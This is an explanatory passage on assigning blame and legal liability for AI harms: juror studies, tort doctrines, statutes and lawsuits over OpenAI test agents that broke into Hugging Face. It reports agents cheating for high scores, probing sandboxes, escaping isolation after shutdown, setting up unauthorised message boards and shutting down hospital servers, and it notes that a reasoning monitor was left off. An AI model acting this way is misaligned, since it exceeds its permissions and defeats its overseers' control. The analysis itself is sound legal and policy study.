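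### Where the machine's share goes

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot assign fault to it. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the machine's share of blame when people learn this. They asked 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to each act as a juror in two of the four stories. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.

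Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often when the AI company's product had contributed to the harm. People assigned some fault to the AI in 37% of judgements about the data-deletion story, compared with 10% for a story where an AI gave safe dietary advice and a friend added dangerous advice.

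In one story, a novelist emailed an unpublished book to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The system learned passages from the book and reproduced them for strangers, and the novelist lost a book deal as a result. Three participants initially assigned the same shares of blame. The researchers then told all participants that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide 100% of the blame again.

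| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Friend (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, second time | 10 | 55 | 35 | excluded |
| Participant B, second time | 12 | 47 | 41 | excluded |
| Participant C, second time | 25 | 30 | 45 | excluded |

Participant A gave all 15 points to the deployer. Participant B gave the deployer 7 and gave the other 8 to the author and the friend. Nguyen and colleagues call B's allocation absolute blame leakage, meaning that some of the machine's blame has gone to someone other than its deployer.

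However, Participant B had not changed the balance among the three humans or companies. Their original shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2, which round to Participant B's answers. Participant C gave the author and the friend more than these rescaled shares, and gave the deployer less than its original share. This change in balance is proportional blame leakage, the stricter measure.

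Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The blame went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in only 26 of 95 judgements (27%). The other two had given the AI all the fault, which makes the calculation impossible.

The two figures are far apart because they rest on different ideas of where the blame should have gone. The 73% is the leakage measured against the rule that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for an employee. Some participants held that view. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Someone who thinks the machine's share belongs to nobody in particular will prefer the 27%. Even that figure may be a little high, since some of the shift in blame could come from participants having second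 thoughts, and no comparison group reconsidered its answers with the AI still on the list.

Still, when fault shifts to the victim, the victim's compensation is reduced, and when it shifts to the user, the victim may be left with a claim against someone who can't pay.

In the last part of the experiment, participants saw how their percentages would translate into payments. For some, the rules set a threshold at which one point of fault could decide whether the victim got anything. Only 10 of 258 judgements changed enough to cross the threshold, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group, but nine of those ten changes helped the victim. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%. Another raised the deployer's from 10% to 51%, on the assumption that it had assured the user his data would be safe, which was not in the story. None of those who explained a change mentioned the rule.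 This is very little evidence, but it suggests that people who adjust blame to reach a result may revise their view of the facts to match.

### The machine as scapegoat

In 2020, only seven of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses in its first allocation of COVID-19 vaccine, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. Stanford's leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". The psychologist Minjoo Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the case to introduce moral scapegoating, in which people blame a machine and so take blame off the humans responsible for it. Joo expected people to do this more when they see the AI as having a mind.

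In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of "mind" they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, they gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

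The other two studies were experiments. In one, with 163 people, some of the stories gave the AI a personality, describing it as a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. People who read those stories blamed the AI more, but they didn't blame anyone else less. In the other, with 101 people, the AI was a fun-loving guitarist called Tony, and readers did blame the company less.

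The explanation may be how the studies asked about blame. The hiker study let people rate each party separately, whereas the other two made the shares add up to 100%. With a fixed total, someone else's share has to fall when the AI's rises, so the method itself produces part of the measured scapegoating. It doesn't determine whose share falls, though, and both times it was the company's rather than the programmer's. The effects in the Tony study were also barely significant, even on a one-sided test, and the company still received more blame than the AI. This is much weaker than scapegoating in the usual sense, where the AI would take far more blame than its part in the harm warranted.

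Asking people to divide a fixed total of blame is closer to a jury's task than to public anger. Jurors often have to divide fault into percentages, while the public can be furious with everyone involved. But people may still trade off blame when they rate each party separately. Meier and colleagues found that blaming a human or machine more led people to blame the other less. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the user was blamed less when a developer was included, even though there was no fixed total to divide.

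Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it. But they asked participants about the AI systems they used in daily life, while Joo asked about the AI in the story. People may think their own chatbot is just a tool and still be swayed by a story about Tony.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of what makes people blame the machine, and finds that the usual factors matter surprisingly little. In the first study, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a woman's job application. They read either no explanation, an explanation that she lacked experience, or an explanation that she was rejected because she was a woman. Giving an explanation did not in itself change how much participants blamed any party. The sexist explanation raised blame of the developer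 and of the company that used the system, but not of the AI. This complicates the argument that AI systems should explain themselves so that people can hold the right humans responsible, because the effect depended on what the explanation said, and few real systems would give a discriminatory reason so openly.

The second study used a hospital scenario in which an AI system classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. After eight hours, she received medication in one version and died in the other. The 406 participants blamed all three parties more when she died, and blame of the hospital increased most.

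Lima and colleagues conclude from the three studies that unfairness and harm have little or no effect on blame of the machine. The most important factor was whether people considered a machine a suitable thing to blame. Those who did so blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. In both of the studies described here, people who mentioned the developer or the organisation using the system when explaining their view of the AI blamed the AI less. This doesn't prove that reminding people of the humans involved would have the same effect, since those who mentioned them may already have seen AI as a tool.

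### Larger harms and unsettled facts

The harms in these stories are small compared with a disaster. Nguyen and colleagues set every loss at $100,000, and the hospital story ends with at most one death. If the hospital result held at a larger scale, blame would grow fastest for the organisation using the system as the number of victims rose. But this extrapolates from one death to hundreds, and people who are grieving or afraid may weigh each party's part less carefully than paid volunteers do.

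The stories also present the facts as established before readers judge who is to blame. Carro and Lagnado begin theirs by telling readers that investigations have confirmed the AI hacked the bank. In the Hugging Face case, the public did not know whose agents were responsible until five days after the company disclosed the break-in. People who form an opinion during such a delay might not revise it when better evidence arrives, and a study that gives readers all the facts at once cannot test whether they do.

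The vignettes also lack political cues, such as a president defending the developer or a senator calling for its executives to testify. In a real incident, some people would probably judge a company by who was attacking it, which could divide people who would have agreed about Henry Brown.

The experiments include no foreign suspect either. The closest is an anonymous scammer in one of the stories used by Nguyen and colleagues. He plays a cloned voice to a woman's husband and persuades him to pay a ransom for a fake kidnapping. The scammer is the only person who meant any harm, but participants could not assign him any fault. They had to divide it among the couple, the fan who had made the recordings, the AI company and its system.

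After a real incident, the public could blame the scammer, or a hostile government if the target were a hospital or a power grid. Such a suspect might draw attention away from a negligent developer, but participants still gave the developer a blame rating of 78 when Brown deliberately ordered the bank hack. They might blame a domestic company less if the culprit were a foreign enemy, because national loyalty would then favour the company.

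### The moral crumple zone

Researchers can most easily compare such experiments with real deaths in driving, but two well-known driving studies seem to disagree. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found that people blamed the machine less than the human driver. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin et al., 2021) found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones.

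Nguyen and colleagues point out that the result depends on the comparison. Awad's team studied a human and a machine who shared the driving and both made mistakes, so people judged the two against each other in the same crash. Franklin's team compared human drivers with automated drivers across difficult situations. The findings are compatible because people can be harsher on a machine than on a human who drives alone, and still blame a human who is in the car and could have intervened.

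The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the technology involved. The person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. According to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), her work draws on historical cases such as Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board.

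After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. One of them tried to lower the nose while the other raised it, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The official investigation blamed poor design and insufficient training, but the public mostly blamed the pilots. Unlike the vignettes, this was a real disaster with many deaths. However, Elish selected her cases, so they show that this pattern can occur but not how often.

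The best-known example involving a self-driving car is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to MIT Technology Review, the first headlines blamed Uber, but within a few days coverage had shifted to the driver's distraction. A year later, Uber was cleared of criminal liability.

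The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the work. It listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as further factors. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

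The driver bore some of the blame. On the path model, the driver had a clear obligation to prevent the crash, since that was the whole job. The driver's capacity to prevent it is harder to judge. A driver who puts the phone away can see more of the road, but research has long shown that people are bad at watching a machine passively and then reacting well in an emergency. Elish therefore wants regulators to ask whether companies give their safety drivers a reasonable task.

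Henry Brown also left an AI unsupervised, but participants gave him a blame rating of only 36. Two plausible reasons for the difference are that supervising the AI was not his job and that his story disclosed the developer's negligence at the same time as his own. In Tempe, by contrast, the public heard about the distracted driver within days but waited 20 months for the safety board's findings on Uber.

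## How courts and statutes divide liability

Public blame does not oblige anyone to pay, so a victim who wants compensation has to sue under a rule that makes the defendant liable. In the United States, four kinds of rule could apply to an AI incident: negligence, vicarious liability, product liability and strict liability. The Hugging Face break-in is a good case for comparing them because OpenAI admits the agents were its own, and the open question is whether that makes it liable.

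### An escaped agent under four doctrines

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the law, the plaintiff (the party that sues) generally has to prove that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the two were closely enough connected, which usually means the loss was foreseeable. Hugging Face could easily prove a loss, since it had to repair its systems. Proving a breach would be harder. Weil thinks the company's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. But testing a less restricted model also has benefits, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a system whose developers cannot verify that it is aligned.

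Weil wrote this in July, within days of OpenAI's admission, and judged the company's precautions "not obviously careless". The case for negligence became much stronger in August, when OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings. A plaintiff can now argue that OpenAI was unreasonable to restart the test so soon after the takeover of its internal service, even if the original test was justified.

Foreseeability is also becoming easier to prove. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (The Straits Times), University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not. Proving that a developer could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

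Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrongdoing, even if the first party was careful. Weil writes that if an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would be liable no matter how well it had hired and trained that person. The doctrine doesn't work for an AI agent because the agent has no legal duties to breach, so it commits no wrongdoing for which the company could be liable.

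Legislators could change that by treating AI systems as if they had such duties, but some victims would still get nothing. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he abandons his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resembled the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing a high score on the test they had been given. An agent that pursued a goal of its own, acquired in training, would resemble the bouncer who left his post. Its developer would probably not be vicariously liable, even though this kind of misalignment is more alarming.

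Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect in its product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. It fits the Hugging Face case badly, because most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never sold. It fits the hospital shutdown better, because the hospitals could argue that an agent able to shut down servers without a person's approval is unsafe by design, and that the developer should have warned customers about the shortcuts it saw in testing. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but plaintiffs are arguing that it does. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes its author's federal lawsuit, which claims that OpenAI's systems are defectively designed products.

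Under strict liability for dangerous activities, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Courts apply this rule to activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. The rule covers only harm from the danger that makes the activity qualify. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if the tiger mauls a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over its water bowl. If the rule covered frontier AI development, Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and how much the damage cost.

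### Strict liability or negligence

Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category because a substantial risk remains even when developers take reasonable precautions. He notes that OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained the models to follow them, and used an isolated test environment, yet the break-in still happened. Warnings disclosed since then weaken this example, because a more careful company might have stopped the agents in time. But Weil's argument doesn't depend on this case, as long as some serious risk would remain at a careful company.

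The two rules give developers different incentives to reduce that remaining risk. Suppose a careful developer's tests carry a 1% chance each year of an escape that costs other people $500 million, an average of $5 million a year. Under negligence, the developer pays none of this if courts consider its care reasonable, so it has no financial reason to run fewer tests or look for a safeguard that courts do not yet expect. Under strict liability, it would pay the average of $5 million a year itself, so it would save money by removing the risk for any smaller annual sum.

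According to Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, supporters of a negligence rule ask whether a company was actually negligent or whether the escape was an unavoidable accident. On this view, it is unfair to make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one. Making developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented might also lead them to give up useful research, although blasting companies have survived under the same rule.

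How well negligence works depends largely on how well courts can work out what reasonable care requires. If Calo is right, they will get better at this as incidents accumulate, and negligence may then work tolerably well for familiar failures. It will work worst for a new kind of failure, where courts have no standard to apply and the developer can truthfully say it was surprised. The first AI catastrophe could be of this kind, though that is an inference.

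Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers strictly liable for some acts by AI systems that would be wrongful if a human did them. The developer would be liable however careful it had been, but only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the act or was negligent. In the hospital case, this rule might not apply because the software company was careless with the agent's permissions. The hospitals would then have to prove that the developer was negligent too.

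Strict liability would not help a victim who cannot identify the defendant. If a criminal used an open-weight model and left no traces, the victim might have nobody to sue.

### The obstacles to criminal charges

The US federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but only if the person does so "intentionally". Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Calo doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the company or an individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway.

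That is a more demanding definition of recklessness than the one in the Model Penal Code, on which many American states base their criminal law. The Code requires only that a person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The warnings before the break-in would matter more under the Code's definition, but prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone understood the risk. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue, which looks more like misjudgement than conscious disregard. Prosecutors would have a better case against a developer that repeated the same test unchanged after such an incident, and a much better one against a user who ordered an attack.

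### Dividing a $10 million loss

When several parties are at fault, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, and state law determines what each must pay. Suppose the shutdown costs the hospitals $10 million. The jury assigns 40% to the developer, 30% to the software company that deployed the agent, 20% to an outside contractor that used it, and 10% to the hospitals for keeping poor backups.

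One set of rules deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the hospitals' 10% share of the fault, so they can recover $9 million. A handful of states still use contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

Another set of rules divides the damages among the defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, while joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole $9 million from any one of them. The first two rows of the table assume comparative negligence.

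| Rule | If all the defendants can pay | If only the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $9 million ($4 million from the developer, $3 million from the deployer, $2 million from the user) | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $9 million, in any combination | $9 million, all from the developer |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

If all the defendants are solvent, the choice between proportionate and joint liability makes no difference to the hospitals. A developer that paid the whole $9 million could normally claim $5 million back from the other two. If the other two are bankrupt, proportionate liability leaves that $5 million loss with the hospitals, which were 10% at fault, while joint liability puts it on the developer, which was 40% at fault. Joint liability seems fairer in this example, but it would also make a developer with 1% of the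 fault pay almost everything if it were the only solvent defendant.

Many states compromise by setting a threshold. In one version, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be liable for the whole amount. The developer in the example would then pay $4 million. Assuming the hospitals' share stayed at 10%, the developer would pay $5 million if the jury put its fault at 50%, and the full $9 million at 51%.

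Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often shifted the machine's share of blame to the user or the victim. They propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help the victim when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

The percentages of fault a jury assigns to a developer and a deployer may not determine what each finally pays. Nguyen and colleagues note that the two companies can agree by contract how to share the risk, so a deployer that wins in court may still have promised to cover the developer's costs.

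### Statutes in California, Colorado and the EU

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316*, no defendant had yet won with this argument, but Air Canada had tried a similar one. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

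The statute bars a defense without creating a new ground for liability, so a plaintiff claiming negligence still has to prove it. Business groups had worried that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer therefore cannot argue that the agent, rather than the company, caused the harm. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, though in practice the two arguments may rest on much the same facts.

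Colorado's 2026 law replacing its AI Act is much narrower. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it covers lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Courts are to divide liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, as under proportionate liability. The rule could apply to a biased hiring tool but would not cover the hospital shutdown or the Hugging Face break-in.

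The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, which means the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

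The directive is less strict than Weil's proposal. In most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could protect the developer of an AI system that failed in an entirely new way. Only natural persons can claim, and the damage must be death, injury, or loss of property or data not used purely for professional purposes. Families of patients who died in the hospital shutdown could therefore sue, but the hospitals and Hugging Face could not. The directive probably does not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, because its developer has not placed it on the market.

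### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face hack. LASST does not claim that anyone hacked its own computers. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to act after Hugging Face declined to sue and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

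LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that break other laws. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". It seeks no damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents.

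A private plaintiff needs standing to sue, meaning it must have suffered an injury of its own. LASST claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, provided that the organisation did not spend it on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could still argue that public briefings are what a group like LASST exists to do.

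The word "knowingly" is a further difficulty for LASST. It uses AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted alone, but this does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its best evidence of knowledge or willful blindness is the internal warnings. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and no ruling had been reported by mid-November 2026.

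On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger case in the same court. The state does not need to show an injury of its own. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, OpenAI would lose the main argument that AB 316 leaves open to it. Bonta alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

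Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, they would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

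Other plaintiffs want courts to restrict AI development. On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending.

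### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The lawsuits against OpenAI are at an early stage, but a jury has already divided blame for a crash between a driver and Tesla, the maker of his car's Autopilot driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

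McGee settled with the plaintiffs, while Tesla went to trial and argued that he was entirely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Florida applies proportionate liability, so the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

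The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

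Uthmeier supports Tesla's appeal, despite his case against OpenAI. He and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia argued in July that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would reduce them to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

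### When the harm is too large

The party responsible for a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer is worth $100 billion, and a $500 million safeguard would lower the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save society $1 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so the safeguard would save the company only $100 million on average, and its owners have no financial reason to buy it. Neither strict liability nor joint liability changes this calculation.

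Weil suggests requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, starting when they first use a model internally or even earlier. Insurers would then have a reason to check the developers' safeguards before anything went wrong. But he concedes that some risks are too large for insurers to cover, or would produce too many claims at once.

For those risks, he proposes punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk that the developer took. A developer would then pay for near misses while it still had money. A cap like Florida's would largely defeat this proposal. If a near miss cost its victim $2 million, the punitive damages could not exceed $6 million, even if the same escape could easily have cost billions. Juries would also have to estimate how likely a disaster was that did not happen, and experts disagree widely about those odds.

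Courts are also slow. More than seven years after the crash in Key Largo, Tesla and the plaintiffs were still arguing about who caused it. After an AI disaster, governments would probably write new rules long before courts reached a final judgment on who was at fault.

Some harm also cannot be compensated. A court can order payments to the families of the dead, but a large enough catastrophe could leave few people to pay or receive them. Courts can act before harm occurs by issuing injunctions, which LASST, California and Florida are seeking. To get an injunction, they have to convince a judge that future harm is likely enough to justify restricting a company now.

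## How AI companies deflect or accept blame

A company whose AI system has caused harm has to explain itself within days, long before any court rules. Its first explanation influences whom the public suspects and what regulators look for, and often nobody else has the records to check it. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people blame someone when they see a harm as avoidable and hold that person responsible. Officials facing blame try to weaken either or both perceptions, and Hood groups their methods into three kinds. He wrote mainly about governments, but AI companies use all three.

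| Kind of blame avoidance | What it involves | AI form |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Excuses, justifications, careful timing, changing the subject | Describing an intrusion as the work of a "rogue" agent |
| Delegation | Arranging for someone else to be responsible, or pointing to someone who is | Naming a testing contractor; blaming the user |
| Choice of policy | Adopting rules and activities that leave little to be blamed for | Terms of use that put risks on the user; pausing risky work |

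(Hood's own name for delegation is "agency strategies", which is easy to confuse with AI agents.)

An explanation that suits a company may still be true. It counts as blame avoidance only if the company offers it mainly to escape blame, and outsiders can rarely prove that motive. They can more easily check whether the explanation is accurate and whether it leaves out something the company did.

### The "rogue agent" explanation

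OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, in a statement whose heading presented the two companies as partners dealing with a security incident. The word "rogue" seems to have come largely from journalists. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the idea to OpenAI, but quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying only "a significant security incident". By October, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) used "rogue agents" for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. In its August account, OpenAI used the word "misaligned" instead and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

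Some critics saw the July announcement as pure publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel complains that OpenAI was blaming the model instead of admitting that the company had messed up an experiment. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, observed that both OpenAI and Hugging Face ended up looking great. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

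If OpenAI made the admission for publicity, it also brought on a Senate inquiry, investigations by several states and lawsuits. Klingebiel himself thinks that companies that advertise how dangerous their products are create their own opposition. Another critic in the same article, the security expert Marcus Hutchins, made a more specific complaint that has held up better. He said OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails, run them in badly isolated environments and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them. A month later OpenAI conceded much of this. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests.

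In a report for Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues, who object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned", treat the break-in as a case of "AI model hazards". They use this term for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They argue more generally that a model's outputs come from human processes and decisions, not from an independent will. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and the limits on what they could do, and deliberately loosened the rules for some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues expect the company to defend itself by presenting the break-in as new and unforeseeable.

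OpenAI's own tests support much of this argument. After the incident, the company measured how often a model attacked its surroundings during the ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. When OpenAI replayed the incident through its newer monitors, they raised the alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). So OpenAI had, or could soon build, safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the harm.

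Twenty House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, wrote to Altman in October that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from the lawmakers. If the report is accurate, the executives' response is harder to excuse than the missed technical alerts, because they would have considered the risk and accepted it for speed.

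### What an ordinary security failure leaves out

The reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that the agents did things nobody had told them to do, and that a better sandbox wouldn't change what they try to do. An international scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly made this case in September. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the panel distinguishes a system that makes mistakes from one that consistently works towards a goal its user doesn't want. Developers can often reduce mistakes by making the system more competent, but if it has an unwanted goal, greater competence can make things worse because the system pursues that goal more effectively.

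OpenAI's account suggests that the problem came from training. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common over a training run. A company that fixed only its network would leave these tendencies in the model, which might repeat the behaviour on a customer's computers. METR had already seen similar behaviour. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it reported some months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

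Access alone doesn't explain the attack either. Some agents with the same way out as the rest found the message board, recognised that the others were hacking real infrastructure and refused to join.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did eventually shut the agents down, but on 8 July, just after it had rebuilt the service they had taken over, the agents found new routes to the internet and set up another message board. The UN panel slightly overstates the other side when it describes cheating as a goal that developers had not assigned. The agents cheated to get the high score that OpenAI had trained and tested them to seek.

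The two accounts are compatible because the habits came from training that OpenAI designed. The House Democrats wrote that the incidents appeared to stem from "alignment issues" and demanded answers from Altman in the same letter, so people can use the term without excusing anyone. The UN panel also found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. "Rogue" is a worse word than "misaligned" because it suggests an agent that has broken away from its maker, which makes the maker's decisions seem less relevant.

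The explanation investigators accept affects the remedy they ask for. If they see only a security failure, they will ask for isolated networks and faster alarms, which companies know how to build. Investigators who see only misalignment may ask for research that could take years and overlook a monitor that someone forgot to switch on. Within days of the admission, Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that experts saw gaps in security, monitoring and alignment together, which remains a fair description.

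### Naming a contractor

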